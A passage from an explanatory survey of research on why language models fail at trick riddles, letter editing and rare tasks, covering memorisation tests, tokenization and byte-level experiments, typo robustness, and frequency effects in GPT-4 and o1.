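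*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) made the altered version easier than the original by removing the trick. In one of its 30 pairs, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply the next day. Each of nine models answered every riddle ten times, and 100 adults answered six riddles each.

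| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The gap has therefore nearly closed for one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is about seven points rather than ten in the paper's statistical estimates, which allow for differences between riddles. The other eight models still did much worse on riddles altered to remove the trick, and about nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was not there.

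To check for recall, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text exactly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 13 of the 30 almost word for word. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to answer the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. This is good evidence that recall accounts for part of the high score on the originals. Recall also makes the comparison with people unfair, because the researchers discarded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the 84.9% is not evidence that models are better than people at solving unfamiliar riddles.

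Memorizing the original riddles did not necessarily lead a model to answer the altered versions wrongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86% of the altered ones. The test is also limited as evidence about current systems, because newer models have since come out. The researchers did not turn on extended reasoning for any model, and they asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. A model that reasons at length might notice that the cowboy's departure on Monday needs no trick to explain it.

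### Puzzles without a familiar answer

A model can also fail a trick question that has no famous original. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asks whether someone who needs a car cleaned should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The car has to be there, so the person should drive. Six of seven models favored walking in all six phrasings of the question. Across this and two similar scenarios, those six got 9 of 108 prompts right in total, and the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18.

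Hiding or contradicting the distance in the question moved every model toward driving, whereas changing the stated goal had smaller and inconsistent effects. The models had apparently learned to associate short distances with walking, and this association outweighed the one fact that mattered. But the test compared the probabilities of the two words immediately after the question, so the models could not generate any reasoning before answering.

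The best evidence that models can do more than recall comes from a Dutch word puzzle. *The Shared Word* (Van Noord and Voors, 2026) adapts a television quiz round in which three clues describe different meanings of one word. For example, the clues for *advocaat* describe a football coach with that surname, an alcoholic drink similar to eggnog, and a profession, since the word is also Dutch for "lawyer". Each clue alone fits many words. The test has 200 puzzles and scores answers by exact match, with no answer options or solved examples in the prompt.

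Nine native speakers gave three independent answers to each puzzle, and 54.0% of their answers were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 88.8%. The best open-weight model in the test, Gemma 3 27B, scored 39.3%. The next table groups the puzzles by how many of the three human answers were correct.

| Correct human answers | Puzzles | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
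| 0 of 3 | 43 | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 78.9% | 95.3% |

Both models did better on the puzzles that people found easier, unlike the models in the French test on their worst topics. But GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people had missed. Van Noord and Voors examined these puzzles and found no single reason for the difference. They concluded that the model seemed better at coming up with possible answers and choosing among them. This fits the errors made by the better of the two annotators who attempted every puzzle. Of the 79 answers this person got wrong, 47 were blanks, so the usual difficulty was finding any word good enough to write down.

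Recall could still account for some of the model's success. The puzzles come from Dutch Wikipedia pages that list the meanings of a word, and the model may have memorized those pages. An ordinary keyword-search program, given the Wikipedia descriptions for 2,087 candidate words, found the right word for 69.0% of the puzzles. A model that had memorized much of Wikipedia could do something similar.

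The effect of reasoning is harder to explain as simple recall of a page. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.9% with reasoning turned off, 19 points lower than with it on. The stored knowledge is presumably the same in both settings, so the gain must come from how the model searches it and checks what it finds. The model also did better with more clues, solving 10.3% of the puzzles from one clue, 63.2% from two and 88.8% from all three, as one would expect if it used each clue to rule out candidates.

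The French and Dutch results are compatible because the two tests are difficult for different reasons. A model that has not stored the name of a cheese cannot recall it, even for a question that the French quiz labels "beginner". The Dutch puzzles use common words and avoid obscure references, so a strong model has probably stored the answer and has to find it. The smallest models in the Dutch test did badly even on puzzles that all three people solved. Fietje 2 Instruct, a Dutch model with 2.7 billion weights, got 10.5% of those right and 4.3% of the puzzles that none of them solved.

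## Experiments on how text is cut into tokens

A common explanation of failures like GPT-3's with reversed words is that a language model receives each token as an identifying number, which does not encode the token's spelling. A model can learn that "objects" contains a j only indirectly, for instance from training text in which people spell words out. If this explanation is right, a model that receives single letters should edit them easily, and splitting the same text into different tokens should change a model's score.

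### One word split in three ways

Most current tokenizers use a version of byte pair encoding. Before training a model, developers run a program over a large sample of text. The program starts with single characters, finds the most common pair of neighbors and joins it into a new unit. It repeats this thousands of times to produce an ordered list of joins. To split a new text, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies every join that fits, in the order of the list.

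Suppose that the list has only nine joins:

```
c+t   o+b   s+t   c+e   ob+j   e+ct   obj+ect   object+s   b+o
```

In "objects", the tokenizer joins c and t, then o and b. It then builds "obj", "ect" and "object", and finally "objects" as a single token. In "stcejbo", the t comes before the c, so the join c+t does not apply, and only s+t, c+e and b+o do. With punctuation between the letters, no two letters are adjacent, so nothing joins.

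| Text | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| objects | objects | 1 |
| stcejbo | st, ce, j, bo | 4 |
| o.b!j/e.c!t/s | each letter and each mark separately | 13 |

Real lists have tens of thousands of joins, so the exact pieces will differ, but common words usually stay whole and unusual strings split into fragments.

These splits suggest why GPT-3 could remove inserted punctuation from two-thirds of words but restore almost no reversed words, though Brown and colleagues did not test this explanation. When punctuation separates the letters, each letter arrives as its own token and in the right order, so the model only has to skip the marks and find the word that the remaining letters spell. A reversed word arrives as fragments such as "st", which the model has to turn into "ts" at the end of the answer. The token does not show which letters it contains, and the input and the answer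 share no fragments.

The inference fits GPT-3's other word puzzles only roughly. Cycling a word's letters leaves long stretches intact ("lyinevitab" still contains "inevitab"), while shuffling them breaks up most such stretches. Yet GPT-3 did slightly better on the easier anagrams than on cycled words. Another possible explanation is that reversed words are rare in training text.

Experiments on later models support the part about inserted characters. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, with every character as a separate token. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, solved 93.0% of them, against 95.6% with normal tokens. Small models lost much more accuracy, with Qwen3-0.6B falling from 58.9% to 24.0%. A sufficiently large model can therefore read text one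 letter at a time, although it doesn't normally receive text that way.

In another test, Zhuo and colleagues inserted a capital A after every character, and Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems. Oddly, it did better with two As after every character. The tokenizer had been merging the single As with neighboring letters. When the researchers forced it to keep every character separate, the model no longer did better with two As than with one. The text was the same under both ways of splitting it, so the split must have made the difference.

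### Models that read bytes

A fair test of the letter explanation has to show that the model understands the instruction. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) does this by asking models to insert, delete, replace and swap letters, and then to do the same with words. For example, adding an "l" after every "t" in "little" gives "litltlle", and swapping "is" and "fun" in "It is fun." gives "It fun is." Other tasks ask the model to spell a word, to put spaced letters back together, or to say whether a word contains a certain letter. Every prompt includes four solved examples.

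The models in the original test date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 to 132 billion weights. They edited words much better than letters. The largest gap was 72.8 percentage points, for insertion by Cohere's Command-R+. The same model deleted letters correctly 72% of the time, so letter tasks also varied in difficulty. Edman and colleagues used only the 1,000 most frequent words, and rarer words would probably have lowered the scores.

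CUTE also tests whether models can tell which of two words is closer to a third, either in meaning or in spelling. All but one of the models chose the word closer in meaning 76% to 93% of the time. On spelling, only Command-R+ and the Llama 3 models did clearly better than chance. One would expect this of systems that learn about words mainly from the words around them.

All of these models read tokens, so their results cannot show what would happen if a model read letters instead. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison using pairs of models trained from scratch. One model in each pair reads ordinary tokens and the other reads bytes, the units in which computers store text, with one byte for each English letter. The table gives scores for the smallest pair, with about 200 million weights per model, and the largest, with about 3 billion.

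| Task | Tokens, 200M | Bytes, 200M | Tokens, 3B | Bytes, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | 17.3% | 99.7% | 31.5% | 99.8% |
| Delete a letter | 24.1% | 99.4% | 41.1% | 100% |
| Replace a letter | 17.2% | 99.5% | 32.0% | 100% |
| Swap two letters | 4.0% | 99.5% | 18.0% | 100% |
| Spell a word | 51.7% | 99.8% | 81.8% | 100% |
| Delete a letter from a random string | 95.4% | 100% | 99.0% | 100% |
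| Delete a word from a sentence | 96.7% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Jeopardy quiz questions | 37.3% | 36.8% | 61.6% | 64.5% |

Using bytes instead of tokens removed the failure at editing letters and hardly changed trivia scores. The small byte model edited letters almost perfectly but answered no more quiz questions than the matching token model. The token models could delete words, so their failure with letters was not due to the deletion instruction itself. This is the strongest evidence that tokens can make a model fail at editing letters without affecting its performance on factual questions.

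The models in each pair were not perfectly matched. They had the same number of training updates, but a byte model takes about four times as many steps to read the same text, so it does more computation. Only the byte models had extra embeddings (learned lists of numbers that represent pieces of input) for runs of five to eight bytes, and an early training phase that handled bytes in groups of four, which let them cover more text.

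These advantages are unlikely to explain the gap. By a rough calculation from the paper's settings, the 3-billion-parameter token model was trained with about six times as much computation as the 200-million-parameter byte model, and on at least as much text. It still inserted letters correctly only 31.5% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the byte model.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on CUTE-style tasks before testing them, so the scores do not purely measure learning from examples in a prompt. The token models' failures are more striking because they persisted after this training. A byte model without this fine-tuning might score well below 99%.

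The small token model deleted a letter from 95.4% of the random strings but from only 24.1% of real words. A random string rarely matches a long token, so the tokenizer presumably leaves it in very short pieces. Length may account for part of the difference, since the paper's example of a random string, "bdj", has only three letters. Still, a person, unlike the token model, would find real words at least as easy as random strings.

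When Wang and colleagues gave byte models and token models the same amount of training computation, the token models predicted text better, which helps explain why developers have kept tokens. Larger token models also did better than smaller ones on every letter task in the table, so tokens make these tasks harder but not impossible, and training can reduce the handicap.

### Spelling a word without being able to edit it

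Models can spell out words that they receive as single tokens, so tokens do not hide spelling completely. Most of the models that Edman and colleagues tested spelled common words very well, although they failed to edit them. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave models three examples such as "hello : h e l l o" and then tested them on single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of 19,724 tokens without a mistake. Amber-6.7B, an openly released model with a smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9% of its own set of tokens correctly.

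To find out where these letters come from, Hiraoka and Inui trained small classifiers to predict them from the numbers inside four models. Each model is a transformer, which replaces a token with a list of numbers called an embedding and then revises those numbers in a series of layers. In the three models with large vocabularies, the classifiers recovered the first letter from the embedding more than 80% of the time, but they did worse on each later letter.

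The researchers then applied the classifiers to the layers, at the point where the model was about to write the next letter. In the upper layers, the classifiers could predict almost every letter. In Llama 3 8B, their accuracy jumped just before the middle of the network. The model therefore seems to reconstruct most of a word's spelling as it writes the word out, rather than simply reading it from the embedding. The evidence on embeddings is less certain than the evidence on layers, because a classifier can miss information that is present. A simpler, linear classifier had failed to find the letters in the embeddings at all.

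This suggests how a model can spell a word and still fail to edit it, although Hiraoka and Inui did not test editing. When a model spells "little", the letters it has already written mark its place in the word, so it only has to work out the next one. When it writes "litltlle" in one go, it has to work out several letters at once without that list to follow, apply the change, and put the result into tokens that may each cover more than one letter.

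Wang and colleagues' results support this. Their largest token model spelled 81.8% of words but inserted letters correctly in only 31.5%. If spelling were the only obstacle, the two scores would be much closer.

### Edits that change the tokens but not the word

A tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, but a model can write one word with several sets of tokens. "Unbelievable" may be a single token, or it may be "un", "bel" and "ievable". Many vocabularies also have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space. A model might therefore treat two versions of the same word as different words.

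Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, looked for this in a simple text-editing task. They put brackets around 5% of the words in news articles, ignoring very common words such as "the", and asked open-weight models with 270 million to 30 billion weights to replace the bracketed words and leave everything else alone. Across more than 11,000 replacements, the models sometimes returned the original word in different tokens. The researchers call this a phantom edit because a reader sees no difference.

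Phantom edits occurred in models of every size, and larger models did not always replace more words than smaller ones from the same family. When Ayoobi and colleagues blocked the tokens involved, phantom edits fell to about 0–5% of replacements. In most models, ordinary failures to replace a word also became rarer. The researchers conclude that the models could already find a suitable replacement, but that the alternative tokens for the original word kept them from producing it.

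Many of the phantom edits may have come from models copying a word and dropping the brackets, without confusing two versions of the word. In Gemma 3 4B, the model the researchers examined most closely, 72% of phantom edits replaced a single token with another, which the paper attributes mainly to versions with and without a space. A word just after an opening bracket has no space before it but usually needs one once the bracket is gone, so copying it unchanged would produce a phantom edit. Blocking those tokens would push the model toward a different word whatever the cause of the failure. The models did fail to make the requested edits, but the evidence that alternative tokens caused those failures is weak.

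### Misspelled and noisy input

The tasks so far ask a model to change letters, but tokens can also matter when the letters only spell out the question. Zhuo and colleagues studied an extreme case. To stop people from cheating in online exams, they inserted invisible characters after every visible one, so a person sees a normal question but a chatbot receives a corrupted copy. With one invisible character after each letter, "the" becomes six tokens.

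The table shows how many GSM8K problems two models solved with reasoning turned on.

| Invisible characters after each visible one | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| One | 57.5% | 88.5% |
| Three | 2.2% | 70.6% |

Most of the damage must come from the noise, since large models lost only a few points when every letter was a separate token but nothing else had changed. The two models also differ widely on this kind of input even though their scores on clean text are almost the same, so a high score on clean problems was a poor guide to how either would handle it.

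Ordinary typing errors are a more practical concern. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter in 10% of the words in a prompt, either replacing it with one from a neighboring key ("expkains") or swapping it with the next letter ("meltde"). The scores below are averages over GSM8K and three tests of reading and common sense.

| Model | Clean text | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
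|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Reasoning did not reduce the harm from wrong keys, which lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 points without it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model more fragile, but this is less certain because they tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 questions from each of four tests. On one of these, about everyday physical tasks, the model lost fewer points with reasoning than without.

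Zhu and colleagues blame the lower scores on the way a misspelling breaks a familiar word into unusual fragments. Longer prompts were not the cause, since adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" hardly changed the open-weight models' scores. In a direct test of the fragment explanation, Llama 3.1 8B solved 64.2% of 500 math problems with wrong-key typos and 66.2% with harmless padding that added as many tokens, but 68.2% with swapped letters. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show whether the explanation is right.

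Other results show that breaking words into fragments is not enough on its own to cause harm. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B text containing the kinds of errors scanning software makes. These errors broke up more words than swapped letters did, yet the model solved 91% of the math problems, against 79% with swapped letters and 95% with clean text. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce fragments that are familiar from training.

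Part of the loss on math problems comes from changes to the problems themselves, not from how the text is cut into tokens. The researchers swapped characters in problems that four open-weight models had solved in their clean form. The models then got 77% of the problems wrong if a swap hit a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Swapping the digits of 51, for example, gives 15, so a person who saw only the altered text would also give an answer that is marked wrong.

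Zhu and colleagues also examined attention, which determines how much weight a transformer gives the other tokens in a text when it processes a given token. Misspelled fragments often received disproportionate weight. Reducing that weight did not help, and on math problems it lowered accuracy by up to 31 points. The fragments evidently carry information the model needs to reconstruct the intended word. When they restored both the original embeddings and the original attention weights, three of the four models recovered 45% to 71% of the accuracy they had lost.

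### What rewriting, separate letters and code can repair

Rewriting a noisy text before answering can help a good deal if all the original letters are still there. Without reasoning, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems that had one invisible character after each letter. An instruction to remove the noise raised this to 66.0%, and a single solved example that included the rewriting step raised it to 78.8%. The model wrote "the" as a whole token rather than letter by letter, which suggests that it had already recognized the word when it began to rewrite.

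Rewriting is less reliable for typing errors, because part of the original text is gone. Spell-checking recovered some of Llama 3.1 8B's lost accuracy on text with wrong-key errors, but lowered accuracy further on text with swapped letters. Asking the model to repair the text recovered half of the lost accuracy on math problems with wrong-key errors. On questions about a passage with the same errors, this repair cut accuracy from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

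In a reversal task, a reasoning model can avoid much of the difficulty with tokens by writing the letters out separately first:

```
s t c e j b o
o b j e c t s
objects
```

The first line splits the word's fragments into single letters, the second reverses those letters, which are now separate tokens, and the third joins them into a word. Models are good at spelling and at joining spaced letters, and Wang and colleagues' results on random strings suggest that they can manage the reversal too. Their largest token model swapped letters correctly in 89.5% of random strings but in only 18.0% of words. The method still depends on correct spelling in the first line.

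Running code avoids the problem more completely. In Python, `"stcejbo"[::-1]` gives "objects", because the program works on characters rather than tokens. The model only has to copy the word correctly and choose the right operation. None of these experiments let models run code, so they measure what a model can do with letters unaided, which may be much less than what a product with a code tool can do. Code helps only with edits that follow an exact rule, such as deleting every "t" from a page, and not with judging whether a customer who typed 15 meant 51.

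## Experiments on how familiar the task and the answer are

Tokenization is one possible explanation for GPT-3's failure with reversed words. Another is that reversed words are rare in training text. But the task, the text in the prompt and the correct answer can each be rare, and each kind of rarity needs its own test.

An early sign that rarity matters came from arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often terms such as particular numbers occur in the Pile, a public collection of text. They then tested how well models trained on the Pile did sums and unit conversions with a few examples in the prompt. In some cases the models were more than 70 percentage points more accurate on the most common tenth of terms than on the rarest tenth. Those models are long obsolete, and the result is only a correlation.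 Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which could itself make a problem easier.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran more controlled tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They predicted that a model would do better on a common task than on an equally complex rare one, and better when the correct answer was probable text. They expected probable input to help too, but less consistently. These predictions applied even to tasks with an exact rule, where probability should make no difference. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. All five models are now out of date, so their scores don't show what current models can do, but they are still useful as evidence about causes.

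### Why an exact rule still leaves room for guessing

A language model's task is to find the output with the highest P(output | input), the probability of the output given the input. By Bayes' rule, that is the same as finding the output that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output).

P(input | output) measures how well a candidate answer accounts for the input, while P(output) measures how likely the candidate is as a piece of text, regardless of the input.

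Take rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "owl" becomes "bjy". For a model that knew the cipher perfectly, P("bjy" | "owl") would be 1, and the figure for any other word would be 0. P(output) would then have no effect. Now suppose that the model is slightly unsure, and that its estimates are 0.95 for "owl" and 0.01 for "own". One of the test sentences was about building a bridge "of their owl". In that position, "own" might be 10,000 times as likely as "owl". With these invented numbers, the products are:

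```
owl:  0.95 × 1      =   0.95
own:  0.01 × 10,000 = 100
```

"Own" comes out about 100 times more likely than "owl", even though the model's knowledge of the cipher strongly favors "owl". To get the right answer, "owl", the model would have to put the chance of "own" producing "bjy" below about one in 10,000. GPT-4 did answer "own".

McCoy and colleagues argue that any system that solves this problem imperfectly should lean toward ordinary text, though they do not claim that a model calculates these two quantities separately. This tendency should be stronger on rare tasks, because the model has seen fewer examples and its estimates of P(input | output) are worse. Rare inputs should matter less often, because neural networks usually cope with new inputs that resemble old ones.

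### Moving words in ordinary and odd sentences

McCoy and colleagues varied the answer without changing the task. They took 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service, and used a language model to replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones. They then shuffled the words of each altered sentence, leaving the first and last in place.

| Probability | Example |
|---|---|
| High | Are they now building a bridge of their own? |
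| Medium | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? |
| Low | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? |

In the reversal and cipher sets, sentences at all three levels averaged about 99 characters and 20 tokens, so neither length nor token count can explain a difference in scores.

Two of the tasks are simple edits that move whole words. In article swapping, the model receives a sentence in which every "a", "an" and "the" has changed places with the next word, and it has to swap each one back. In reversal, it receives a sentence with its words in reverse order and has to restore the original order. The prompt for each task includes one solved example. The table gives GPT-4's scores on these edits and on three tasks that involve letters.

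| Task | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Swap articles with the preceding word | 83% | 2% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

(Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "-ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray".)

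The two word-level edits tell us most about the causes, because they don't require the model to know how any word is spelled. Difficulty with letters inside tokens therefore can't explain a fall from 83% to 2%. GPT-4 evidently had some grasp of the swapping rule, but it rarely applied it correctly when the correct output was a jumble.

One of the medium-probability sentences shows how the errors arise. GPT-4 received this:

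```
Hal distributed props the across park the and he takes more in.
```

Here the rule only changes "props the" to "the props" and "park the" to "the park". Everything else should stay the same, including the odd ending "he takes more in". GPT-4 made both swaps but also changed the ending to the more natural "he takes in more", so the whole answer is wrong under exact match. It made a similar error in reversal. The correct answer to one item began "True, not was totally he pleased", and GPT-4 moved "he" earlier, which made the sentence slightly less strange.

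In article swapping, the input and the answer share nearly all their words, so if one is improbable, the other is too. To separate the input's probability from the answer's, McCoy and colleagues made four versions of the task from the ordinary sentences.

| Instruction | Input | Correct answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap with the previous word | for moment a | for a moment | 65% | 83% |
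| Swap with the next word | a for moment | for a moment | 32% | 62% |
| Swap with the next word | for a moment | for moment a | 23% | 57% |
| Swap with the previous word | for a moment | a for moment | 1% | 5% |

When GPT-4 was asked to swap each article with the previous word, it scored 83% if the correct answer was grammatical and 5% if it was not. This supports the claim that the familiarity of the answer matters more than that of the input. But when GPT-4 was asked to swap each article with the next word, the two scores differed by only five points, so an ungrammatical answer does not always lower accuracy so much. Text of the form "a for moment" seems especially hard for the model to read or write.

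In a narrower, more direct test for such repairs, the researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one and encoded the result in rot-13. When decoding the sentences, both models restored the ordinary word more often than they gave the correct one. For example, a plan to collaborate with "otters" became a plan to collaborate with "others". This habit is useful when the odd word is a typing error. People have it too, and McCoy and colleagues expected human volunteers to make some of the same repairs, though they did not test any. When the text being edited has unusual names or deliberate oddities, the errors will tend to look like good English.

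The formula also predicts that when a model has barely learned a task, P(input | output) should be about the same for every candidate, so the model's choice should depend on P(output). With a shift of 10, GPT-4 often answered with well-known sayings. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". On average, its answers were 68 single-character changes away from the correct text, compared with 3 for rot-13.

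Not every error fits this account. When GPT-4 decoded text with a shift of 2, it wrote "decryption" instead of "decision", even though "decryption" is a much rarer word. The cipher vocabulary in the prompt apparently influenced the answer.

Counting gave a similar result to the sentence tasks. GPT-4 was better at counting a list when the correct total was a number that people often write. Its accuracy at counting words correlated at 0.84 with how often the total appears in web text and at 0.70 with the size of the total. The researchers also compared twelve common totals, such as 30 and 75, with the numbers one or two above and below them. The models did much better on the common totals, although the average size was the same. A model that counted roughly and then gave a round number would produce this pattern, so the higher scores on round totals don't show that the models counted those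 lists more carefully.

### Common and rare versions of one task

To test the effect of a task's frequency, McCoy and colleagues paired common tasks with rarer ones of similar complexity. In web text, ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places (rot-13) are about 60 times as common as ciphers that shift by 2, because people use rot-13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints on forums. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4's scores are below.

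| Task | Common version | Rare version | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 13 | Shift of 2 | 51% | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | Second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical | Reverse alphabetical | 80% | 32% |
| Disguise a sentence | Pig Latin | The same with "-uv" for "-ay" | 39% | 13% |
| Calculate | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 33% | 0% |

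The calculation with 9/5 and 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the other calculation has no special use. GPT-4 did better at the conversion when the prompt labeled it as a temperature conversion, including for temperatures people rarely convert. Even an uninformative opening sentence helped.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether the paired tasks are equally hard. The cipher pair is convincing because a person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 could also decode a shift of 2. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, so it appears in many explanations of ciphers, and a shift of 1 is the obvious first example.

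The acronym pair is weaker evidence, because second letters may be harder to extract as well as less familiar. GPT-4 could spell almost every single-token word in a separate test, but Hiraoka and Inui's work on other models suggests that a token's first letter is easier to recover than its later ones. For sorting, the researchers used numbers as a control, since people mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so working backwards is evidently not hard in itself.

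The most closely matched tasks were versions of Pig Latin that differ only in what they add to words beginning with a vowel. For example, "and" becomes "andway" in one version and "andhay" in another. GPT-4's accuracy at writing them rose from 23% for the rarest version to 42% for the most common.

The frequencies are estimates, since OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data. McCoy and colleagues searched public collections of web text for phrases such as "in alphabetical order", and checked the mentions of ciphers by hand because ROT2, for example, is also the name of a gene. GPT-4's accuracy does not always follow these estimates. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the main collection, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents, since rot-13 appears mostly on forums and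 the other two shifts mostly in explanatory text.

All five word puzzles had the same answers, so improbable answers cannot explain why GPT-3 did worst at reversing words. The rarity of the task could still explain it, although McCoy and colleagues did not measure how often people write words backwards.

### When the input is unusual

The probability of the input had little or no effect on most tasks. GPT-4 encoded 21% of ordinary sentences correctly in rot-13 and 11% of the scrambled ones. Unusual input made no statistically significant difference to its scores for reversing sentences, writing Pig Latin or forming acronyms. The effects on counting were inconsistent and mostly very small.

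The exception was a trivia task. When asked for the birthdays of public figures, GPT-4 was right 99% of the time for the people mentioned most on web pages and 23% of the time for those mentioned least. A model can't work out a birthday from a name, so it has to have memorized the date. Reversing a list works the same way whatever the words are, so a model that has learned the procedure doesn't need to have seen the particular list. Familiarity with the subject therefore matters much more in trivia than in text editing, where familiarity with the result is more important.

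Rot-13 allows a direct comparison of input and output because encoding and decoding are the same operation. Shifting a letter by 13 places twice in a 26-letter alphabet returns the original letter. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly but encoded only 21%. Length may explain part of this gap, because the encoded text takes more than twice as many tokens and exact-match scoring counts any error as a failure. Reversing a list of words avoids this problem. GPT-4 scored 97% when the output was an ordinary sentence and 86% when it was a reversed one, while GPT-3.5 scored 74% and 46%.

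Unusual formatting can also lower accuracy. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 39% of the time when they were written in lowercase words, but only 17% when the words alternated between lowercase and capital letters, as in "tWo HuNdReD". Alternating the letters makes the words look strange and also changes how they are split into tokens, so the result doesn't show which of these caused the drop.

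### Whether better prompts remove the effect

Most of these prompts only described the task, with one example where the description might be ambiguous, and asked for an answer, so they may understate what the models could do. McCoy and colleagues accept that other methods would raise the scores. However, they argue that one task is harder than another for a language model, not that a model is incapable of either, and a fair comparison only requires the same kind of prompt for both tasks.

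Asking GPT-4 to decode ciphers step by step or letter by letter raised its accuracy substantially, but it still did better with common shifts and probable answers. With the letter-by-letter method, the difference in accuracy between shifts of 13 and 2 was no longer statistically significant, although the difference between 13 and 12 was. Giving the models several solved examples did not remove the effects of task frequency or probability either. In some cases, examples helped more when they resembled the test item.

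The reply supports the scientific claim, since a gap that persists under several kinds of prompt needs an explanation. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to use a model, because the gap doesn't matter in practice if some method raises both scores to nearly 100%. For tasks with exact rules, running code is such a method. McCoy and colleagues noticed in informal use that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks.

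### The same tests on a reasoning model

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested it on some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Reasoning at length before answering might have removed the bias toward ordinary text if that bias came only from answering too quickly.

o1 scored much higher than GPT-4, but its scores still depended on how probable the answer was. In decoding rot-13, o1 got 47% of the least probable sentences right and 92% of the most probable, compared with GPT-4's 13% and 51%. The gap was 45 percentage points for o1 and 38 for GPT-4. The other three tasks, including article swapping and reversal, showed the same trend, though o1 did especially well on article swapping.

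The frequency of the task mattered much less for o1 than for earlier models. On all five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 had similar scores for both versions. It formed acronyms from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time, while GPT-4 had scored 3% on the second-letter task. But when both scores are close to 100%, a test can't show whether one version is harder.

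The researchers therefore made two of the tasks more difficult. For sorting, they used lists in which every word began with "i", so that the model had to compare later letters. It then did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. For the ciphers, they used less probable sentences, and o1 did better with a shift of 13 than with the rarer shift of 12, although it had done about equally well with both on ordinary sentences.

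The length of o1's working gave another measure of difficulty. OpenAI hides the working but reports how many tokens it contains. On all four tasks that varied the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more for the rare cipher and for second-letter acronyms, even though its accuracy was almost the same as on the common versions. On the other three pairs of common and rare tasks, the number of tokens hardly differed.

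McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources for the remaining bias. One is the text o1 generates as it works through a problem. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) had found that probability affects what models write in their intermediate steps. The other is that o1 may consider several lines of reasoning and favor the one that leads to a more plausible answer. The researchers could not distinguish between these because o1's working is hidden.

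### Unfamiliar languages and exact copying in 2026

o1-preview is an old model, so its scores on ciphers and sorting do not show how well current systems do. Two tests from 2026 use different tasks but are relevant to the same question.

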